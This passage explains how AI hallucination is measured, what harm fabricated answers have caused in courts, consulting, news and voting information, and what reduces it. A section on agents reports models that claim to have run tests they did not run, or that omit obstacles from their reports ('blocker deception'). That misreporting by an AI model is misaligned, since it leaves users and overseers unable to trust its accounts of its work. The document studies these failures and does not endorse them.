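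Models can also improve at different rates on recall and search. The FACTS tests from Google DeepMind (2025) score models separately on recall, web search, answers based on a supplied text, and questions about images. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55% on the search test and 35% on the recall test. Scores were generally lowest on images. Gemini 3 Pro led overall in December 2025 with an average of 68.8%, but a model's average could hide a weakness in the area someone needs.

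### Summaries of a supplied text

A model given the relevant document shouldn't fabricate for lack of knowledge. Since 2023, Vectara, which sells software for searching and querying documents, has measured how often models fabricate anyway. It gives each model a text to summarize and uses its own detection model, HHEM, to check whether the text supports the summary. The rate is the share of summaries, not of individual claims, that fail this check.

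Vectara's original texts became too easy to summarize, and the best models' fabrication rates fell to around 1%. In November 2025, the company switched to a larger and harder set, intended to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both had rates above 10% on the new set because the documents were harder, not because the models had become worse at summarizing.

These rates also use the older sense of "hallucination", so a model fails if it adds a correct date from memory and passes if it copies a few sentences from the source word for word. That is a reasonable standard for a tool that summarizes contracts, but a good score is weak evidence of how accurately the same model will answer a question from memory.

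### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues designed *HalluHard* to resemble demanding professional use. It contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Except in the programming tasks, the tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims.

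A judging system built around GPT-5-mini then picks out individual claims and searches for each cited source. It reads the full text, including PDFs, and decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test is a hallucination. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper is real and the citation is accurate, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

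The researchers used 100 questions from each of the legal, research and medical sets and checked up to five claims per reply. The table shows the results for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
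| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The lowest failure rate in the study, about 30%, was for a model that could search. The same model failed on 60% without search. But with search, Claude did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases.

The averages are somewhat suspect because they mix two units. The legal, research and medical figures are shares of claims, while the programming figures are shares of whole replies. A reply fails if it contains even one invented function or package.

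In the other three domains, the models usually cited a real source and got its contents wrong. Without search, 28% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims about research had a faulty reference, while 74% included content the source didn't support. Search cut the faulty references to 6%, but 52% of claims still included unsupported content. For Claude Opus 4.5, search reduced faulty references from 39% to 7% and unsupported content from 84% to 30%. Fan and colleagues suggest that models get references right more often than contents because titles appear in many places online, whereas the details of a paper often appear only in the paper. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so they sometimes cited papers they couldn't read.

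An unsupported claim can still be true, so the 60% doesn't mean that three fifths of what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote was false. For example, a model may attribute a correct fact to the wrong paper. This still misreports the paper, and a reader who checks it won't find the claim there.

On tasks that needed citations, errors became more common later in the conversation. The model's input includes its own earlier replies, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. On programming tasks, errors became less common, apparently because the requests got narrower. A conversation might begin with building a whole program and end with fixing one function.

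Reasoning before answering helped some models. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning switched off and 28.8% at the low setting. More reasoning did not steadily lower the rate (33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high), partly because it led to longer answers with more claims to get wrong. The two DeepSeek models, one with reasoning and one without, had almost the same average rate.

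Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions, some about obscure but real things, such as paintings in local galleries, and some about things they had made up. Models were more likely to abstain on the made-up ones, so a test that uses only invented names will make models look more cautious than they are. The training text may contain enough about a real painting to make its name seem familiar but not enough to supply the answer. Similarly, when asked about Andrej Karpathy's papers, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized his name but named the wrong paper.

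### Missing images and files

If a user asks what a chart shows but the image didn't upload, the correct reply is that there is no image. OpenAI tested this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the company reported that o3 had answered confidently about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 9% of the time.

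This kind of test avoids much of the trouble with denominators. No right answer about the chart is available, so the fabrication rate is the same whether it is calculated over all questions or only over those not answered correctly. A model also can't do better by knowing more. The figures therefore isolate the tendency to produce an answer because the user asked for one, and they show that developers can greatly reduce it from one generation of models to the next.

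OpenAI also tests models with tools that fail. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test with a broken search tool, in which an honest model has to report that the search failed instead of making up results.

### Agents' reports of their own work

Many people now use models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and then report what they did. An agent may say it ran tests when it didn't. An incomplete report may also leave the user believing that the work is finished, even if every sentence in it is true. Fact-checkers can't catch either problem by comparing the report with the web, so they have to check it against the log of what the agent did.

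In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a step backward of this kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company calls this "blocker deception" in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces.

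"Deception" suggests an intention that the results don't establish. An agent could leave out an obstacle because its training rewarded reports that looked complete, much as accuracy scoring rewards guesses. The effect on the user is the same either way. The tests set up situations in which omissions are likely, so the results show that the new models are worse in those situations but don't measure how many ordinary reports are incomplete.

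In conversations chosen to represent ChatGPT traffic in 2025, OpenAI classed 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of replies from GPT-5 with reasoning as deceptive. These figures depend on OpenAI's own definition and graders, and they cover false accounts of the model's own actions and reasoning, not every factual error.

Some testers now fail a whole piece of work if it contains a hallucination. Artificial Analysis runs 120 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, in which agents produce documents from source files. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

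### Errors in the graders

Models grade nearly all of these tests, since people are too slow. In the human check of *HalluHard*, two postgraduate students took around ten hours to review ten replies containing just over 120 claims.

Grading is most dependable when answers are short. Jackson and colleagues compared four models' grades with those of human graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with the humans most. Some answers are still hard to grade. If a stricter grader marked "25" as wrong instead of partially correct in the coal coke example, the model's hallucination rate would rise even though its answer hadn't changed.

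Long answers are harder to grade. The two students agreed with each other on 92.5% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The *HalluHard* judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, and an older system, SAFE, agreed with it on 81.8%. SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can mark a true claim as unsupported when the evidence is in a table or footnote. A gap of two or three points between models in *HalluHard* therefore means little, although errors by the judge could hardly explain the difference between 30% and 60%.

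Models that check citations can also wrongly flag real references as fabricated, especially when the papers are recent. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested such models on 300 genuine papers from machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Every model wrongly flagged far more of these as invented than it did papers from 2021 to 2023. The models also caught more of the fake references, but only because they flagged nearly everything. Such a checker would make any chatbot that cites recent work appear to fabricate references. *HALLMARK* does not rank two of the models against each other, because they were 0.3 points apart and the leader changed between sessions.

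False alarms also make the differences between good and bad models look smaller. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. A model that errs in 2% of summaries would appear to err in 6.7%, and one that errs in 10% would appear to err in 13.5%. The second model would seem to make only twice as many errors as the first, although it makes five times as many. Vectara's researchers encountered the limits of automatic detection in their own work, and their paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces a replacement called FaithJudge, which gives the grading model examples of hallucinations labeled by people.

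### Errors from the choice of questions

Test designers look for questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes is useless for comparing them. Artificial Analysis tries its questions on models from many companies and keeps the set difficult. *HalluHard* takes half of its research questions from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The resulting fabrication rates are higher than someone who mostly asks about famous people and popular recipes would see, but may be about right for a specialist who asks about obscure papers.

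A test made up of questions that one model failed is biased against that model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a hallucination test on cases that users had flagged. Such cases are realistic, and they show whether a known failure persists. But if an old model and a new one are equally accurate and make their mistakes on different questions, the new one will look much better on the questions that the old one got wrong. A fair comparison would also need the questions that the new model gets wrong and the old one got right.

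### Is fabrication becoming rarer?

Testers keep replacing their tests, which makes long-term trends hard to follow. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests intended to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, avoided this problem by taking 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeating the original experiments on 20 newer models, released between July 2024 and September 2026 by eight developers. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared the effect's strength in September 2026 with the original. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

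Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Invented references were among the expired findings. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. A finding can count as expired even if the problem still occurs at a fifth of its original rate, which here would mean that 11% of references were fake.

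Invented software packages and hallucinations about niche subjects had lessened but not disappeared, which fits the *HalluHard* results. Without search, 28% of GPT-5.2-thinking's research claims and 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's had faulty references, even though both models came out long after GPT-3.5. *HalluHard* asked about obscure papers and counted a reference as faulty if the work didn't exist or its details were wrong. Both models are also older than the ones that did well on the 2023 prompts. A current model will probably cite real works in a general literature review, but it may not do so on a narrow question, and it may misdescribe what the works contain.

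The 44% of findings that expired may not be typical of flaws that attracted less attention. Developers hear about famous failures and try to fix them, and the 2023 prompts have been public for years.

The findings on flattery are more mixed than those on invented references. One of the three findings that grew stronger is that models praise a piece of work more when the user says they like it. But six of the eleven findings about flattery and deception no longer held, including the finding that models abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. That behavior used to produce hallucinations directly, by replacing a true statement with a false one.

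## What harm have fabrications done, and who has been held responsible?

Courts have produced the largest public record of what happens when someone relies on a false answer, which benchmark rates don't measure. The other side has a reason to look up every case a lawyer cites, and a judge who finds an invented one often explains the consequences in writing.

### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in law. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

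The database Charlotin describes in *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries concern fake citations, but some involve other material. In one, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a submission that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

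The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, began in New York as a passenger's injury claim against an airline. In March 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief opposing the airline's motion to dismiss. They had used ChatGPT for the research because their subscription to a legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. The brief cited and quoted at least six decisions that don't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more invented citations.

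On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, and punished them both for the original mistake and for defending the cases after the court had questioned them. OpenAI was not a party, so the court did not decide whether the company shared the blame.

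Outcomes vary for people without lawyers. That same month, a court in Maine dismissed a complaint that cited two invented cases and ordered the person who filed it to pay legal fees and costs. In May 2023, the Court of Appeal in Western Australia dismissed an appeal that relied on fictitious authorities but imposed no penalty.

### Why the count is not a rate

Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered, and that hallucinations are not a major problem. The count alone can't show whether that is right. It depends on four quantities:

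$$\text{count} = N \times h \times d \times r .$$

Here $N$ is the number of court filings prepared with AI, $h$ is the share that contain hallucinated material, $d$ is the share of those that somebody detects, and $r$ is the share of detected cases that lead to a decision Charlotin finds. Nobody knows any of the four. If $N$ were 200,000, the count would be 1,000 whether 1% of filings contained hallucinations and 50% of those reached the database, or 10% contained them and 5% of those reached it.

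The database held 129 cases from 12 countries in mid-2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, 2025). It held 1,455 by 17 May 2026 and, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026), 2,184 by 10 October. Some of this growth came from more searching and more tips from readers. About two thirds of the October total came from the United States, where Charlotin finds court information easier to obtain, so this share isn't evidence that American litigants are more careless. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

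More recently, the number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Robert reported 117 a little over halfway through the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. These figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Falling use is an unlikely explanation, since Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students and graduates working at firms for the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or the errors may be getting harder to notice. An opponent can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. The second kind of failure was more common in *HalluHard*. The count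 could therefore fall faster than the number of misleading filings.

### A consultancy's report

No opposing lawyer checks a consultant's report. In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the rules and computer system that automatically penalize jobseekers on welfare who don't meet their obligations.

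Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague, the constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford, with a nonexistent book whose title was outside her field. Rudge told the Associated Press in October 2025 that the report contained up to 20 errors. The most serious was an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, because it misstated the law to the government in a report on whether the government was complying with it.

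Deloitte reviewed the report and confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong. A corrected version appeared in early October. The quotation was gone, and the technology site Ars Technica counted 127 references, down from 141. The new version also included the first disclosure that the consultants had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It did not say that AI had caused the errors, though a nonexistent book with a real author's name is typical of fabrication.

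The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge disagreed. He told the Guardian that the new version often replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claim had not come from any particular source. This is a good argument against treating fake references as a clerical problem, because correcting a reference that was added after the claim was written doesn't show that the claim has any support.

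In both the Mata and Deloitte cases, the professional who passed on the fabrication bore the financial cost, rather than the company that made the model.

### Answers about the news

Most people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot have no professional to blame for it. Several organizations have tested the answers chatbots give the public. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They assessed accuracy and sourcing, whether each answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it gave enough context.

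They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Another 20% figure covers answers with major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. The 45% therefore includes problems other than hallucination, and even the 20% mixes invented details with outdated ones. For example, some chatbots named Francis as the current pope after his death. Unlike an invented quotation, that answer had been true for twelve years, and a model needs newer information to correct it.

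Reuters noted alongside the results that OpenAI and Microsoft had previously said they were trying to reduce hallucinations, and that Perplexity had advertised 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its research modes. None of this rebuts the broadcasters' findings, and Perplexity's figure came from a different test. The broadcasters did the grading themselves and have a commercial interest in how chatbots use their journalism.

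Forum AI, a company led by Meta's former head of news partnerships, Campbell Brown, later tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors, which would mislead readers who judge an answer by its appearance.

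### Answers about voting

Mistakes about voting can do direct harm, because a person who misses a deadline can't vote. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. According to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the researchers took questions word for word from Google's popular autocomplete suggestions and asked about every candidate in 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

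In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers had one of these faults, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Across all types of question, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. Forum AI's figure was 36%, but the two groups asked different questions and graded the answers differently.

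In November, NPR reported the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the website that voters use. The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the website, which is important evidence against Anthropic's objection. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

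The 13.9% combines outdated and inaccurate answers, so it doesn't show how many were fabrications. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, counted the two separately when it tested six models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It found that 6% of answers were outdated and another 6% inaccurate. Election rules change between elections, so a model can repeat a wrong date from an old web page without inventing anything. Rules also differ between states and often between counties, so even the "inaccurate" answers may include rules that a model took from the wrong state.

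An official website would settle most of these questions, but chatbots often don't direct people to one. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that accuracy had improved, but chatbots directed people to their state's election site less than half the time. Chatbots also failed to answer some questions, especially in Spanish. In the midterm test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

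None of these groups followed real voters, so their figures show only how often a chatbot could have misled someone. Nobody has counted the people who missed a vote because of a chatbot.

### The Munich ruling against Google

When a chatbot gives a false answer about a particular person or company, the victim may never have used the chatbot, and the developer may or may not be responsible for the statement. In May 2026, a German court held Google responsible for such a statement.

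The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's model writes above ordinary search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publishing house's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also described subscription traps, frequent name changes and links to other companies with a bad reputation, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. A second search six days later produced similar accusations.

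The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February, first by letter and email and then through Google's online form. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. The companies applied for an injunction, and Munich's regional court granted most of it on 28 May.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. Under German case law, a search engine has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. In LG München I (2026), the court held that this rule did not apply, because the overviews were Google's own statements. The model had written them in its own words, arranged them under its own headings and added advice. More importantly, they contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the disreputable companies,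 and the first source listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

The court also considered why search engines have special protection. Nobody could find much on the internet without them, and they can't investigate every page they list. But people can search without AI Overviews, and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. Extending the protection to overviews would also leave victims with nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages never made the false claims and Google would have to remove only claims that were obviously illegal.

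Finally, Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court replied that people don't escape responsibility for a statement just because readers could disprove it. The overview was complete in itself, with no indication that it might be unreliable. If users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of its value.

The preliminary order forbids Google to repeat the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and makes it pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers had sworn that they had no connection to the other companies, and the court treated the overview's claim as untrue because Google offered no substantial evidence to the contrary. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it would appeal. It maintains that overviews "reflect" what is already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's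 AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That defense is weak here because the court found no page that made the central claim.

### Walters v. OpenAI

A year earlier, OpenAI had won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group and asked for a summary. ChatGPT at first replied that it couldn't open links. It then produced a summary that described the radio host Mark Walters as the group's treasurer, accused of embezzling its money. Walters had never held that post, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl soon worked out that the summary was false and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI.

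The Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial, on three independent grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and Riehl's own disbelief. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, as he had to show because he was a public figure. The court noted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about them. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not recover other kinds of damages.

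The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove fault. The publishers wanted a court order to make Google stop, which German law allows against whoever causes the harm, even if they weren't at fault. The Munich ruling therefore doesn't establish that Google would owe damages. The cases also differed in who saw the claims, since one skeptical journalist saw the claim about Walters, while Google showed its accusations to anyone who followed a suggested search.

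The courts seem to disagree about warnings. The Georgia court counted them in OpenAI's favor, while the Munich court gave little weight to users' general knowledge that AI makes mistakes. But Riehl had received a warning from ChatGPT that it couldn't read the document, and Google's overview contained no comparable warning.

It also helped the publishers that they had complained to Google before they sued. The Munich court accepted that a duty to check an overview might begin only when someone points out a problem, but found that Google had failed to check even after the complaint. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, so he could not recover punitive damages under Georgia law.

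## What reduces fabrication, and by how much?

When the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT for cases, it had no access to a law library. Giving a model documents to read is an obvious remedy for fabrication. Developers can also compare several answers to the same question, train a model to report its own uncertainty or failures, and withhold answers that look doubtful. Each method misses some errors, and each adds expense, takes time or withholds some correct answers.

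### Giving the model documents to read

A chatbot with retrieval turns the user's question into a search query. A search engine searches the web, or a private collection such as a law library, and returns the passages that seem most relevant. The model receives these passages along with the question and writes an answer from them, usually with links. Retrieval helps most with facts that were missing from the training text or have changed since it was collected.

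The search can fail to retrieve the right document because the collection doesn't include it, the document uses different words from the question, or the model can't open it, as with the PDFs in *HalluHard*. The chatbot may then answer from memory instead of reporting that it found nothing, and any links beside the answer make it look researched.

The model can also misread a document it has found, for example by mistaking one side's argument for the court's decision. Vectara's summary tests isolate this problem because the tester supplies the text, so the model doesn't have to search.

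A model may also cite a real document for a claim that isn't in it. The model may take the claim from memory and attach a link because the page covers the same subject. On research questions in *HalluHard*, models with web search made unsupported claims far more often than they gave faulty references. Some of those claims may have been misreadings of the source, which a grader who has only the reply and the source can't always distinguish from claims made from memory.

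A developer can check whether the search is at fault by giving the model the right document. If the model then answers correctly, a better search engine or a larger document collection should help; otherwise they won't.

### A test of legal research tools

Legal publishers were early sellers of retrieval, and some advertised it as a way to avoid hallucinations altogether. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these publishers' products. The researchers registered their questions in advance, so they couldn't pick ones that the tools were known to get wrong. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and answers without a supporting source counted as incomplete.

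The table shows the results. The last column leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the published figures, as are the approximate ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | about 18% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | about 25% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% | over 40% |

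Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a similar share of all queries. But Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to fewer than four queries in ten, and more than 40% of those answers were hallucinations. That was about twice the rate for Lexis+ AI, so lawyers had more reason to trust an answer from Lexis+ AI.

In one example, a tool stated that a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules makes certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court can't overlook a missed one, but the paragraph doesn't exist. The claim about the deadlines is probably wrong too, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that deadlines under a related provision are not jurisdictional. A made-up paragraph is harder to catch than a made-up case because the rules themselves are real, and a lawyer has to open them to see that the paragraph is missing.

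Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, objected to an early version of the study, arguing that it had tested the wrong product, Ask Practical Law AI. According to TaxProf Blog, the researchers then tested Westlaw's tool as well, and it hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. A LexisNexis executive told Law360, in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate than the study found. Both figures could be right if customers ask easier questions than the researchers did, but outsiders can't check whether they do without the company's data.

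LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading these results with caution because the products tested appear to be older versions. *HalluHard* is more recent, and the two models it tested with web search still failed on about a third of their claims about legal cases. But these were general chatbots searching the open web, and *HalluHard* counted claims instead of queries, so it doesn't show whether the legal publishers' tools have improved.

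The model that reads the documents matters as much as the search. In 2025, OpenAI checked replies to ordinary ChatGPT requests, with web browsing switched on for every model. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
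| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

With extended reasoning, GPT-5 made about a third as many errors per claim as o3 and still gave nearly as many correct facts per reply, so its lower error rate didn't come just from writing less. OpenAI was measuring its own products, but it tested them on the kind of request people make, which most benchmarks don't cover.

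### Comparing repeated answers

A model that is making up a date will often give a different one each time. A developer can therefore check for fabrication by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the answers disagree. But a model can also word the same answer in many ways, and a simple text comparison would count those differences as disagreement. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this problem with semantic entropy, a method they presented in *Nature* in 2024.

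Their method groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, and a language model makes that judgment. If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g .$$

It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. (When the developer has access to the probabilities of the model's words, the method can weight the answers by these instead of counting them.)

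Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It replies "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. Grouping the replies by wording gives four different answers and an entropy of 1.28. Grouping them by meaning leaves two answers, with shares of 80% and 20%, and an entropy of 0.50. If the model named ten different cities, the entropy would be 2.30 by either method.

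Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUC for predicting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. They split longer texts, such as biographies, into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied.

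Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently, including misconceptions from its training text and strong but wrong associations. A model that answers "Sydney" all ten times when asked for Australia's capital gets an entropy of zero, the same as one that always answers "Canberra". Farquhar and colleagues claim only that the method detects arbitrary errors. It also raises false alarms when a question has many correct answers. A model asked to name any city in Australia could give ten different correct answers.

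Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds more. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested is a similar method that needs only two answers. A probe takes even less computation because it reads the model's hidden states while the model writes a single answer. The best probe that Obeso and colleagues trained also did better than semantic entropy on long replies. But a probe needs labeled training data and access to the model's weights, whereas anyone who can send questions to a chatbot can compare its answers.

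### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers encourages models to guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that a model also gains from stating how likely it is to be right. The model reasons about a problem, gives an answer and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

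$$R = c - (q - c)^2 .$$

The second term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions. The table shows the reward at three levels of confidence.

| | States 90% | States 50% | States 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.01 |

A bluff that fails is therefore expensive, while a wrong answer labeled as a wild guess costs almost nothing. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward works out to

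$$p^2 - (q - p)^2 .$$

The model's expected score is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. That score is then $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some scoring rules for forecasts would not work here. A common alternative bases the penalty on the logarithm of the probability, as pretraining does. Under that rule, a model that states 50% confidence and is right half the time would score −0.19 on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1, the value of a right answer.

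Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They gave the model irrelevant text with every question, along with both paragraphs for a third of the questions, one paragraph for another third, and neither for the rest. The model therefore often lacked facts it needed, as a chatbot does when its search fails.

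Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence. An error of 0.37 means confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. The models were also tested on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
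|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also did slightly better than a second model trained only to judge the first one's answers, which takes more compute to run. On unfamiliar tests, ordinary training made calibration worse than in the base model, while the new reward roughly halved the base model's error to 0.21, which is still large. A user who saw "80% confident" on an unfamiliar subject would not know whether to read it as 60% or nearly 100%.

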